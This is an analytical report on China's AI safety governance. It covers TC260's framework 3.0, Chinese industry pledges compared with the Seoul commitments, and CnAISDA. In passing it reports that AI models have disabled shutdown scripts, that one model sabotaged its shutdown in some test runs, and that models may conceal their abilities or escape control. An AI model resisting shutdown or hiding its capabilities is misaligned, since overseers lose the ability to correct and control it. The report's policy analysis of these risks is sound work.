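Version 3.0 also treats embodied AI separately, meaning robots and other machines that act in the physical world. A robot may misread its surroundings because the light changes suddenly, or injure someone because its model hallucinates. In a warehouse or a fleet of vehicles, one faulty machine can cause others to fail. In an interview on state television, Wen Yuheng, a specialist in AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, called the separate treatment of agents and robots a structural change in governance. Wen reasoned that the internet mostly copied events from the real world into a virtual one, whereas agents now send the effects of virtual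 actions back into the real world. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) carries excerpts from the interview in English.

### Open models, closed models and self-improvement

Chinese developers release many of their best models as open weights, while the leading American developers mostly keep theirs closed. Version 3.0 criticises both approaches, although a Chinese committee could easily have criticised only the closed one.

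The company that makes a closed model designs its safeguards alone. The rules are opaque and hard for outsiders to audit, and users can't adjust them to their own needs. Anyone who has a copy of an open model may be able to remove, weaken or bypass its safeguards, and the developer can't repair every copy at once. A company can correct a dangerous flaw in a closed model for all its users within a day of its discovery, while copies of an open model may keep such a flaw for years.

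The criticism of open models leaves out their advantages, some of which matter for safety. Chinese developers have promoted open weights partly because cybersecurity teams can inspect and modify the models for defensive work, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). TC260 also does not conclude that developers should keep their most capable models closed. In the fuller Chinese text of Wen's interview, in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the interviewer mentions that version 3.0 prohibits certain acts by people who download and use open models. These prohibitions make users at least partly responsible, and they would be difficult to enforce once a model had spread abroad.

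The preface goes further into frontier risk than anything in the first version. TC260 writes that AI has already shown a "self-accelerating" trend, in which models learn, optimise and recursively improve themselves. In recursive self-improvement, AI helps to build better AI, which then helps to build the next generation even faster. TC260 asks whether people will be able to predict and control the speed and direction of this process.

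The warning is striking for an official Chinese document, and Thorbecke singles it out, but the preface calls only for "attention and vigilance" in response. The closest the principles come to a plan is a promise to study common international guidelines for catastrophic risks. A regulator who took the warning literally would want to know how much of a laboratory's research its models already do, but the five principles don't call on developers to report that.

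### The people who draft it

TC260 publishes the framework under the CAC's guidance. 新华网 names two organisations that helped to draft version 3.0, the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's own Data and Technology Support Centre. It identifies the other participants only as specialist bodies, research institutes and companies. Carnegie Endowment attributes the release of version 2.0 to TC260 and CNCERT. *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025) adds that leading companies also took part in that version.

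In January 2026, TC260's secretariat published a related draft practice guide on the safe application of AI, which gives a clearer picture of who these companies are. It names 22 of the organisations that contributed to it. Most are state institutes, including CNCERT, the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Centre and information centres for health, education, transport and emergency management. Zhongguancun Laboratory in Beijing, the Shanghai AI Innovation Centre and two state-owned banks also took part. The six technology companies are Volcano Engine (ByteDance's cloud business), Kuaishou, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei, Xiaomi and Ant Group.

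These companies have good reason to take part. They know which tests are feasible, and a rule that suits their existing products costs them less to follow than it costs a competitor. An engineer on a drafting team can also change the text before the regulator sees it. This access matters more when other routes to influence are weak. Geopolitechs observes that scholars still debate AI governance intensely, but that many of their discussions seem to have little effect on policy.

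The list doesn't show what each organisation asked for or whose views prevailed. It also covers only one guide, on applications, and different companies may have helped with version 3.0. The state's involvement is more certain. Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's support centre, spoke to state media about version 3.0, and the same name appears among the individual drafters of the January guide.

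Companies have more say in the drafting done by TC260's working group on AI safety than in its leadership. Zhou Bowen chairs the group, and its four vice-chairs all come from state institutions, including an evaluation centre. Zhou's laboratory has published its own frontier risk framework, so Zhou has experience of turning a general worry about dangerous capabilities into specific thresholds. The vice-chairs' institutions have more expertise in network attacks, product testing and crime.

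TC260's own publications in 2026, including the January guide and the one on OpenClaw, show a strong interest in applications and agents.

### From framework to standard

Version 3.0 is advisory, but Wen described it as a "yardstick" that regulators can use when supervising companies. According to China Daily, he also said companies have a commercial incentive to follow the recommendations, since doing so should make it easier to win users' trust. The Carnegie Endowment similarly regards the second version as a non-binding text that may preview technical standards and possibly regulations.

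The theory that officials could use the framework as a yardstick is plausible because they already use a recommended standard this way when they judge filings. But that standard has a pass mark for every test. The framework only describes the risks of deception and escape, so an official would have to decide what counted as a failure before using its warnings against a company.

In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on the website of China's national radio, Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies describes three intended layers of assessment: companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators review them and make spot checks. She adds that tests should change as the technology does. This structure would also be reasonable for frontier risks if the third parties and regulators had the necessary skills.

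Some parts of the framework have become more specific documents, including the labelling rules and guidance on emergency response. Version 1.0 had called for plans and drills for AI incidents, and in 2025 China issued a TC260 practice guide that helps providers of generative AI services grade incidents and respond to them. AI Safety in China covered the guide in the same issue as the revised Cybersecurity Law. A practice guide is a technical document from the committee's secretariat and ranks below a national standard. It can still matter a great deal during an incident, because a company that has already decided who can switch off a service will spend less time arguing about it.

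The January 2026 guide moved another part of the framework, the advice on deploying and running applications, closer to becoming a standard. Its title describes it as "general provisions", and the involvement of drafters from health, education and transport suggests that TC260 may be planning guides for individual sectors.

Measures on frontier risks have progressed less. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reported that these risks featured in plans for technical standards early that year, but the finished standards left them out. The grading scheme was still an appendix to the framework in September 2026. The idea of registering systems above a threshold of computing power or reasoning ability has not visibly affected filing.

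Drafters tend to write standards for things people already know how to check, such as whether a video carries a label or a provider has an emergency plan. Researchers are still working out how to tell whether a model is concealing its abilities, and a bad standard could be worse than none if companies passed it and stopped looking. This is a fair reason to leave deception out of the early standards, but a weaker one for leaving out weapons, because developers outside China have tested for weapons risks for several years.

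Rules for agents may develop faster because businesses want to buy agents. Other bodies besides TC260 are also writing rules. In June 2026, Xinhuanet, the website of the state news agency, worked with CAICT and other organisations to publish a guide to the safety of AI assistants. The guide also has five levels, but they measure protection instead of danger. A level 1 assistant has basic safeguards, while a level 5 assistant should withstand advanced and persistent attackers. An assistant must run risky operations in a sandbox and have a person review them, payments need human approval, and medical advice can't replace a doctor. Assistants for government offices also need a review for "ideological security".

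The guide stresses that assistants should draw on authoritative knowledge, and Xinhuanet's announcement recommends the news agency's own archive as a source. A state news organisation thus helped write a safety guide and then advertised its own product as a way to comply with it. The requirements may still be sensible, but buyers should know that the organisation profits from them.

### Development as the "first priority"

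TC260 begins the principles of version 3.0 by giving development and safety equal weight. In the same sentence, it calls innovation and development the "first priority" and preventing risk the "starting point" and ultimate aim. Officials can therefore cite this sentence either to help an AI company or to stop one.

In its principles, TC260 calls for regulators to tolerate new technology and use regulatory sandboxes, where companies can try things out under supervision and make mistakes without the usual penalties. It also calls for timely action against risks to the public, national security and human survival. The principles don't specify when a developer should pause training or withhold a model.

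Wen argues for a "dynamic balance", in which safeguards become stricter when a project proves riskier and looser when it proves safer. He denies that there is a fixed trade-off between safety and innovation, and maintains that safety doesn't hold innovation back, since unsafe innovation does more harm than good. His dynamic balance is close to the logic of Western frontier frameworks, which tie safeguards to the capabilities that tests reveal.

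The Chinese government has been much clearer that it opposes slowing down. When Anthropic's chief executive proposed a coordinated slowdown of frontier development in September 2026, the Foreign Ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering". Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, discusses that response alongside Xi Jinping's statement in Washington the same month that AI must stay under human control. President Trump also opposed a slowdown, so Beijing's position was not unusual. A government can consistently want both rapid progress and human control, as long as methods of control improve quickly enough.

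A major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged in late 2025 that artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at most intellectual work, could escape control. It ranked the problem as a medium-to-low priority because it considered this unlikely in the near term, according to Concordia AI. Less than a year later, version 3.0 of the framework described models that had disabled their shutdown scripts. The two judgements are compatible, since a model that ignores one command is still far from a system that nobody can stop, but they suggest different priorities for the people who write safety tests.

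For now those people have more basic work to do. Wang, the official from the CAC's support centre, told state media that compliance testing still had gaps. China urgently needed regular professional tests for polluted training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of models' guardrails, 央广网 reported. Wen's dynamic balance depends on such tests, because nobody can tighten the safeguards in time without first measuring the risk.

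## The industry commitments of 2024 and 2025, set against the Seoul commitments

Neither the filing tests nor TC260's framework sets a level of frontier risk at which a developer must hold back a model. Three Chinese start-ups promised to set such a level themselves in a pledge that the British and South Korean governments announced in May 2024. Seven months later, a larger group of Chinese companies, including those three, signed a domestic pledge, drafted by a state institute, that contains no such promise.

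### What the Seoul signatories promised

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, usually called the Seoul commitments, date from the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy in an online archive of AI laws and policies, gives the eight clauses that describe what a company should do:

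- **I.** Assess a model's risks throughout its life, including before release and, where appropriate, before and during training. Take account of tests by outside evaluators and governments, again where appropriate.
- **II.** Set thresholds at which a severe risk would be "intolerable" without adequate safeguards. Explain how the company chose them, give examples, and monitor how close each model is to crossing one.
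- **III.** Explain which safeguards will keep risks below the thresholds, such as changing a model's behaviour or protecting its unreleased parameters from theft.
- **IV.** Set out what happens if a model reaches a threshold. The company continues only if it judges that the remaining risk is below the threshold. In the extreme case, it promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".
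- **V.** Keep investing in the ability to do all this.
- **VI.** Assign roles, responsibilities and enough resources to the work.
- **VII.** Tell the public how the company is carrying out the first six clauses, unless this would increase the risk or give away too much commercial information. Share further details with trusted parties, including the home government.
- **VIII.** Explain how outsiders take part in the assessments, if they do.

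The signatories also affirmed existing good practices, including red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, and rewards for outsiders who report flaws.

Clause IV is the strongest promise in the text, but it depends on clause II, which lets each company choose its own thresholds. A company could set one so high that no model would reach it. The requirement to publish and explain the thresholds is meant to prevent this by letting outsiders object.

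The definition of frontier AI leaves another gap. The commitments apply only to models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", so a company some months behind its competitors could argue that the commitments don't cover its models.

Three of the eight clauses mention the signatory's home government, which for a Chinese company is the Chinese government. A Chinese signatory could therefore set its thresholds on the advice of the CAC or the MIIT and share its confidential test results only with them. The Seoul commitments were a foreign initiative, but they didn't require a Chinese company to report to foreign officials.

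### The three Chinese signatories

Zhipu, now known as Z.ai, was the only Chinese company among the first 16 signatories. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, reports that the organisers had approached Chinese companies before the summit, so others had the chance to join.

MiniMax and 01.AI, a developer of open-source language models founded by the investor Kai-Fu Lee, joined the Seoul commitments on February 7, 2025, according to MLex (2025). The chip designer Nvidia and the American start-up Magic joined the same day, bringing the total to 20 companies. The UK government last updated its official list, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), on that date.

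DeepSeek and Alibaba's cloud business had still not signed the pledge by the summer of 2026, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026). The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, grades nine developers in the index. Alibaba is nonetheless connected to the pledge through its backing of Zhipu and MiniMax.

Frameworks were due by the Paris summit, which opened three days after MiniMax and 01.AI joined, so those two could hardly have met the deadline. Zhipu had had almost nine months. By December 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models. None of the 12 was Chinese. Mistral of France, Inflection AI of the United States and the Technology Innovation Institute of Abu Dhabi had published nothing either, while IBM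 and Samsung had published documents that METR didn't count.

Z.ai has given conflicting accounts of whether it has published a safety framework. In a survey for the Future of Life Institute (2025), the company answered that it had published one and was implementing it. The institute still recorded the framework as published that November, although METR's list had no such document. In the 2026 survey, Z.ai chose the answer "No official Safety Framework published (yet)".

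The company may at first have counted an internal policy or a general statement about safety. Its later answer is more believable because it agrees with METR's list and a company has little reason to understate what it has done. For MiniMax and 01.AI, METR's list is the most recent evidence. None of the three appears to have kept the central promise, and by July 2026 Z.ai was 17 months late.

Z.ai may still have some of what a framework would describe. It told the Future of Life Institute that it had a written emergency plan, a named incident commander, a 24-hour duty roster, and round-the-clock contacts in the relevant government agencies. It also reported a live emergency drill, which it hadn't claimed a year earlier. Its Safety Center has more than ten technical staff, who work on immediate product safety, such as stopping users from bypassing a model's refusals.

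One of Z.ai's answers is stricter than OpenAI's. Z.ai said it had a written policy of notifying a regulator if tests showed that a model exceeded its "unacceptable-risk" threshold, even if it never released the model. OpenAI said it had no such requirement. But the question defined the threshold as the one in the company's own safety framework, and Z.ai hasn't published a framework, so only the company, and perhaps a regulator, can know what would trigger the notification.

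Z.ai also said it had an internal plan for keeping artificial general intelligence under control. In 2025 it said it preferred not to publish the plan because its models hadn't reached that level. In 2026 the reason it gave was that the field was developing rapidly and the solutions were uncertain. The second reason would justify publishing a plan and revising it, as companies are expected to do under the Seoul text. They may change their approach as the science develops, as long as they tell the public and give reasons.

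Publishing a framework is only a first step. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the twelve published frameworks and found that a company combining their best practices would score 54%, three times the median. Several leading Western companies have since weakened their promises to pause, which outsiders could notice because they had the earlier versions to compare.

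### The Chinese pledge of December 2024

CAICT drafted the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments and published them through the AIIA in December 2024. The first 17 signatories included Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei, Ant Group, ByteDance's cloud business, DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. The other seven were the computer-vision companies SenseTime and Megvii, the speech-recognition company iFlytek, the business software company Fourth Paradigm, the security company 360, the state-owned telecom operator China Mobile, and the AI unit of China Telecom, which is also state-owned. The large-model developers Moonshot and StepFun were not among the first signatories.

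AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) translates the companies' registered names literally into English, so readers may miss DeepSeek, which appears as "DeepQuest". 01.AI appears as "Zero One Everything" and MiniMax as "Xiyu".

The pledge has six commitments. The first commits a company to put someone in charge of AI safety, set up a specialised team, define "realistic safety risk baselines" and manage risk from development to deployment. The company also commits to taking "appropriate safety measures" when it releases open-source models. The second requires red-teaming before each release or update. For large models, testers should prioritise general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law.

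The third and fourth commitments cover data and infrastructure. Companies promise to detect poisoned training data, encrypt the data they hold, run regular penetration tests (simulated break-ins) and prepare for incidents. In the fifth, they promise to disclose safety measures and tell the public about each model's abilities, limits and risks. The sixth covers research, including work on bias and "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots.

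Singer found enough shared language, some of it identical, to conclude that the Seoul text probably inspired the Chinese one. He sees a familiar pattern in which Chinese institutions launch a domestic version of an idea before China joins the international one. China announced its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the Bletchley Declaration, the statement from the first AI safety summit, in November 2023. Singer hoped that more Chinese companies would sign the Seoul commitments in Paris, and within two weeks MiniMax and 01.AI did. No other Chinese company has signed since, so the pattern has held for only two of the 16 companies that had signed just the Chinese pledge when he wrote.

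### What changed in July 2025

On July 26, 2025, members of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network that includes Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT, launched a second text at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Its English title, the China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework, translates *anquan* as both "security" and "safety". Although it is called a framework, it is a pledge for the whole industry, whereas the frameworks that Seoul signatories promised are policies for their own models.

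IT之家's *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (2025), a report by a Chinese technology news site, prints the framework in full in Chinese and English. The first five commitments are almost unchanged from 2024. The sixth now includes assessing how people might misuse AI in frontier fields and preventing misuse in "high-risk scenarios". A new seventh commitment covers international cooperation on safety, along with public education and skills training.

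The revision also removed the sixth commitment's reference to "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots, the closest the 2024 text came to loss of control, from both language versions. The drafters may simply have been making room for the new material, but the change left the pledge stronger on misuse and weaker on loss of control, two months before TC260 made loss of control one of its principles.

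| | Seoul (May 2024) | AIIA (December 2024) | CnAISDA members (July 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety team | Roles, responsibilities and enough resources | A leader in charge and a specialised team | As in 2024 |
| Red-teaming | Internal and external, for severe and novel threats | By expert testers, before each release or update | As in 2024 |
| Baselines or thresholds | Thresholds for "intolerable" risk, with reasons and examples | "Realistic" baselines | As in 2024 |
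| Stop condition | No development or deployment if safeguards can't keep risk below the threshold | None | None |
| Open-source measures | None | "Appropriate" measures | As in 2024 |
| Disclosure | A published framework and information on how the company applies it | Safety measures, and each model's abilities, limits and risks | As in 2024 |
| Outside review | Tests by outside evaluators and governments, "as appropriate" | General "oversight of all stakeholders" | As in 2024 |
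| Frontier risks | The subject of the whole text | Research, including on "uncontrollable elements" | Assessing and preventing misuse |
| International cooperation | Thresholds in line with international agreements | None | A commitment of its own |

### Baselines without a stop condition

The most important difference, shown in the third and fourth rows, is that the Seoul commitments attach a consequence to their thresholds, while the Chinese text specifies none for its baselines. The Chinese phrase translated as "realistic" in the 2025 version is also softer than the English. It means roughly "in line with actual needs", which leaves each company free to decide what it needs.

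Suppose the company behind Lantern, the invented chatbot, trains a much stronger successor. Its testers discover that the new model can find unknown flaws in the software that controls power stations and write working attacks that exploit them. If the company had signed the Seoul commitments and kept them, it would already have published a threshold for this kind of ability. It could limit access to the model or retrain it, and test again. If nothing brought the risk below the threshold, it would have to withhold the model.

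Under the Chinese pledge, the company would have to test the model, put someone in charge of the risk, and tell the public about potential dangers, for instance in the model's documentation. It could then release the model, even as open weights, provided it took measures it considered appropriate.

Singer suggests that the drafters left out red lines because the government is counting on AI for economic growth and, after its crackdown on technology companies during the pandemic, wants to avoid looking too restrictive. This explanation is more convincing than the mixed membership, which might be another reason. A telephone company has little use for a rule on dangerous models, but a stop condition would not burden it either. Ignorance of the risks is a poor explanation, at least by January 2026, when CAICT's own report described an experiment in which an OpenAI model avoided or sabotaged its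 shutdown in seven of 100 runs.

The Chinese texts contain some useful commitments that the Seoul text lacks. The promise on open-source releases matters most in a country whose leading developers give away many of their best models, though nobody has defined the promise's term "appropriate". The commitments on poisoned data, penetration tests and incident response are also more specific than the Seoul text's general promise to invest in cybersecurity. But they barely cover theft of an unreleased model's parameters, which the Seoul text mentions twice.

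Neither Chinese text mentions the government among those who should receive information or help set the baselines. The state is involved through those who wrote the pledge and those who follow it up.

### Did DeepSeek refuse to sign?

AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, a commentary on CnAISDA, described the 2025 text as a second round of commitments from which DeepSeek and some other important companies were "conspicuously absent". If so, DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese developer, had backed away from a promise within eight months of making it. One reader replied that the document was only the AIIA's plan for future work, so no company had signed it yet.

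The text does not fully support either account. It identifies those launching it as "members" of CnAISDA, which are institutions, and the published version names no companies. According to IT之家, CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, presented the text with representatives of Tsinghua, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Electronic Information Industry Development Institute. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report on AI safety governance, counts 22 signatories to the 2024 pledge. For the 2025 text, it mentions only that CAICT led the launch.

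DeepSeek's absence is not evidence of a retreat, because there is no sign that any company signed. But the document consists of seven commitments, which its preamble calls "our code of conduct", so the reader was wrong to call it a work plan. The plan was in the accompanying announcement, which promised that CAICT would work with "signatory companies" to put the text into practice through disclosure and testing. The confusion may have started because "signatory companies" could mean those that signed in 2024 or those that would sign later.

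### CAICT as convener, secretariat and checker

CAICT is involved in every stage of the Chinese pledges. It drafted the 2024 text and led the work on the 2025 one. It provides the AIIA's secretariat, and Yu is also the AIIA's secretary-general. CAICT hosts the companies' disclosures on its website, tests their models, and is leading the development of an industry standard on how companies should manage AI risks.

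The pledge is voluntary, but the MIIT's backing through CAICT gives it more weight because, as Singer points out, Chinese industry initiatives usually follow government priorities closely. According to Singer, the recommendations AIIA working groups made in 2019 and 2020, and the industry pledge that accompanied them, laid the foundation for China's binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A company that signs an AIIA text may therefore be seeing an early version of a future obligation.

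The arrangement is less reassuring as outside review. CAICT needs companies to help it write its standards and to buy its tests. In its 2026 report, it thanks Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and China Mobile, all signatories, for guidance and support. According to ChinAI, the report's four authors have affiliations with CAICT, the AIIA, the MIIT and the Ministry of Public Security. They are well placed to know what companies do, but CAICT has few incentives to announce that a prominent member has broken its commitments.

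The first follow-up came in July 2025, when 18 companies disclosed how they were carrying out the commitments. CAICT reports 43 practices under six headings, one for each commitment. Topics include the structure of safety teams, risk-management plans, baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency response. CAICT calls the practices "typical", so they are probably a selection. The total is therefore a poor measure of how much the companies do, even though it is well below the 108 there would be if every company had given one example for each commitment.

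The report doesn't name the 18 companies or quote any of their baselines. The reader who objected to the AI Frontiers commentary wrote that DeepSeek was one of the 18. If so, DeepSeek took part in the follow-up to the 2024 pledge in the same month it had supposedly dropped out.

Elsewhere in the report, CAICT cites Alibaba as an example of how a company sets red lines, with compliance points covering personal information, content, model safety and intellectual property. For frontier risks, it recommends that companies decide how much risk they can accept. Its example is OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, although it had collected disclosures from 18 Chinese companies six months earlier. CAICT describes the Seoul signatories as having promised to complete specified tests before release, but omits the thresholds and the promise to stop.

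Nobody has publicly checked the disclosures. In January 2026, CAICT still described testing whether they were true and whether the practices worked as something industry could do in the future. The following month it extended its safety benchmark to deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse, so in principle it can now check the claims most relevant to frontier risk. But it has usually published results without naming the models, so if a signatory's model behaved very differently from what the company had disclosed, the public might not learn which company it was.

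### The agent commitments of February 2026

The AIIA's next pledge concerned AI agents. AI Safety in China reports that thirteen Chinese companies signed it in early February 2026, but doesn't describe the terms or name the signatories. It is therefore unclear whether they include the companies whose agents have the most users.

The AIIA had been working on standards for agents before OpenClaw became popular, and the companies signed the pledge at about the time of the first official warning about OpenClaw. Companies can evidently agree on a pledge faster than on a standard. A pledge can also focus on a single product, whereas the 2024 text had to suit both a chatbot developer and a telephone company.

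A state policy on the use and development of agents followed later in 2026. China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* links it to regulators' decision, just over two weeks earlier, to block a foreign takeover of the agent company Manus. China Policy concludes that Beijing now regards agents as strategically sensitive. As after 2019, state action followed a pledge, but the order alone doesn't prove that the pledge influenced the policy. The OpenClaw warnings and the Manus case gave officials separate reasons to act.

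### Why companies sign

The simplest explanation for the Chinese pledge is that the companies wanted regulators' goodwill. The research institute that invited them belongs to the ministry that writes standards for them and promotes their industry. Signing also required little extra work, because a company that files a chatbot with regulators already has to test its answers, check its training data and audit its code. The state is also a customer or owner of some signatories. Zhipu's prospectus describes the public sector as a significant source of revenue, according to ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO*, and China Mobile is state-owned.

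Reputation abroad explains better than goodwill at home why the three start-ups signed the Seoul commitments, since signing brought them no obvious advantage in Beijing. It put three young companies on the same short list as OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. Alibaba was already well known and didn't need that exposure. ChinaTalk notes that both Zhipu and MiniMax are eager to present themselves as developers of foundation models first, possibly to persuade investors to fund research or to gain credibility in a field that Western companies dominate.

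DeepSeek had the world's attention by February 2025, but Beijing may have limited what it could say publicly. The Future of Life Institute cites a Reuters report that Beijing had instructed the company not to speak to the media without approval. If so, DeepSeek would probably have wanted permission before joining a list kept by the British government.

The Chinese pledges were also written with foreign opinion in mind. The 2024 preamble describes self-discipline as key to earning "the trust of the global community". The 2025 English preamble refers to the trust of "the international community", but the Chinese sentence beside it refers to the trust of society, so each language seems to have been meant for a different audience. The launch was also international, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known scientists to warn about advanced AI, attending.

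Conviction cannot easily be ruled out as a motive. In October 2025 Z.ai's chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. According to the Future of Life Institute, nobody in the corporate leadership of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind had signed it. The statement could embarrass Z.ai, which competes to build ever more capable models, and no Chinese regulator had asked for it.

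Z.ai's missing framework counts against this explanation. Z.ai could publish its thresholds now, without a ban or anyone else's agreement, and it already claims to have a policy for telling a regulator when a model crosses one. Zhang may well be sincere about superintelligence, which is still a distant prospect for Z.ai, but less willing to accept limits on the models it sells now.

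## The China AI Safety and Development Association and the academic institutes

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), whose members launched the 2025 industry pledge, exists because a few scientists and policy scholars pressed for it. They wanted China to have an equivalent of the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States announced at the Bletchley summit in November 2023. Most of these scientists and scholars work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and some advise the government.

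### From Bletchley to Paris

Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, reconstruct the history from dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents and media reports. They single out four people. Andrew Yao, who runs Tsinghua University's AI college, is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Xue Lan, a State Council adviser, heads Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, leads Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences has briefed the UN Security Council on AI risks.

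At a Beijing conference in June 2024, several Chinese panellists supported creating a national safety institute. A month later the Communist Party's Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy for the next five years, called for a system to supervise AI safety. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then began competing to become the Chinese institute, and people set up websites claiming to represent it. Zeng had already announced his own "Chinese AI Safety Network".

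In November 2024 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes held its first meeting, in San Francisco. China had no institute to represent it and was not among the ten founding members, though individual Chinese experts attended some sessions. DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025), an analysis from Stanford University, leaves open whether the organisers kept China out or Chinese officials had been too slow.

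CnAISDA debuted on February 11, 2025, at a side event of the AI summit in Paris. Its founding document calls on scientists and governments to agree on red lines, and on early warning thresholds for AI that "may pose catastrophic or existential risks to humans". It also calls for a global ability to "curb the proliferation and operation of dangerous models". This was a bold request, given that Chinese developers openly release many of their best models. Fu Ying defended open models in a newspaper article the same week, conceding that they may be easier to misuse but arguing that their transparency makes problems easier to find.

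The association's website was only in English. "Safety" comes before "development" in the English name, while the Chinese name reverses the order and describes a "research network". Singer and colleagues suspect the order reflects what each audience wants to hear.

### Eight institutions and no known staff

The eight founding members are Tsinghua University, Peking University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and two research bodies under the MIIT. One of those two, CAICT, drafted the industry pledges. The other, the China Center for Information Industry Development, is a more surprising choice because it has done little on AI safety and is better known for coordinating industry bodies such as the semiconductor association. It may be there to provide administrative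 support or to represent development interests.

Forming a network meant the government didn't have to choose among institutions that all had a claim to the role. But Zeng's Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance is not a member, although the CnAISDA website lists Zeng as an expert.

CnAISDA's legal status is unclear. DigiChina found no clear sign that it was a government office, though every member is under state supervision. Fu wrote that it had government support. Huo Fupeng, an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, confirmed that support in July 2025, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), which covers that year's World AI Conference in Shanghai. This was the first public confirmation by an official, but "support" could mean anything from funding to informal encouragement.

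AI Frontiers reported that by October 2025 CnAISDA still had no dedicated staff or budget. Its most recent description of itself comes from the Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026), an account of a workshop that CnAISDA organised in July 2026. The account calls CnAISDA a "collaborative network" that represents China, but does not give its legal form, headcount or budget, or mention any power to demand information from a company, test a model or delay a release.

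### Compared with the British and American institutes

Britain's AI Security Institute (originally the AI Safety Institute) is part of the government. It has £50 million a year and had more than 100 full-time staff by mid-2025. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of the Department of Commerce. Congress allowed it up to $10 million for 2024, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute. Singer and colleagues give no figure for its staff. Its position has been less secure than the British institute's. Its founding director resigned soon after President Trump took office, and the department renamed it in June 2025, though it kept many of its functions. As far as outsiders can tell, CnAISDA borrows all its researchers from its members.

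The difference in access is larger. In August 2024 the American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before release. It and the British institute then jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release, and published reports on both. These arrangements are voluntary, but no account of CnAISDA mentions anything comparable.

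Developers file chatbots with the CAC before launch, but nothing requires them to show unreleased models to the people at CnAISDA's member institutions who know how to test for weapons capabilities or deception.

CnAISDA has no test results of its own to publish, but some of its members do. Shanghai AI Laboratory published an assessment of 18 models in 2025, while CAICT has usually withheld the names of the models it tests. The American centre named DeepSeek's models in an evaluation it published in September 2025. Political rivalry makes it easier to criticise a foreign company, so a better test of any national institute is whether it publishes unfavourable results about domestic developers.

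### What the academic institutes do

Tsinghua is the centre of the network. CnAISDA's address and phone number are at the university, and Tsinghua's institutes mostly do different work. Xue's institute studies AI policy, advises on Chinese rules and organises international conferences. Yao's Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences does technical research. At the 2026 workshop, Yao presented the institute's work on safety benchmarks and on automating the evaluation of frontier models, and named misuse, loss of control over long tasks and "cognitive erosion" as the main risks.

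Fu's centre specialises in security and diplomacy. It runs an unofficial dialogue on AI and international security with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, mentions this dialogue as an example of building confidence between rival powers. Diplomats call such talks "track 2". The participants are scholars and former officials, so they can explore ideas without committing a government.

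The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which Zeng directs, opened in September 2024. According to Singer and colleagues, it serves the city of Beijing much as a national institute would serve a country, and appears to evaluate Chinese models for safety. Zeng and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge head the list of contributors to the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, which also includes Alibaba's cloud business and CAICT. This mixture is typical of the field, so "academic" has a looser meaning here than it would in Britain.

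The 2026 workshop, held seventeen months after the launch in Paris, had more than 70 participants, including visitors from Britain, the United States, India and South Korea. The agenda included the role of AI safety institutions.

### A lecture to the Politburo

In April 2025 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top 24 officials, held its second study session on AI. Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, briefed them. The official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response.

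In a July 2025 speech at the World AI Conference, Zheng warned that an AI in charge of its own training might develop beyond what people could predict or control. Zheng had not spoken publicly about frontier safety before, according to Concordia AI. It is not publicly known whether the Politburo heard the same warning in April.

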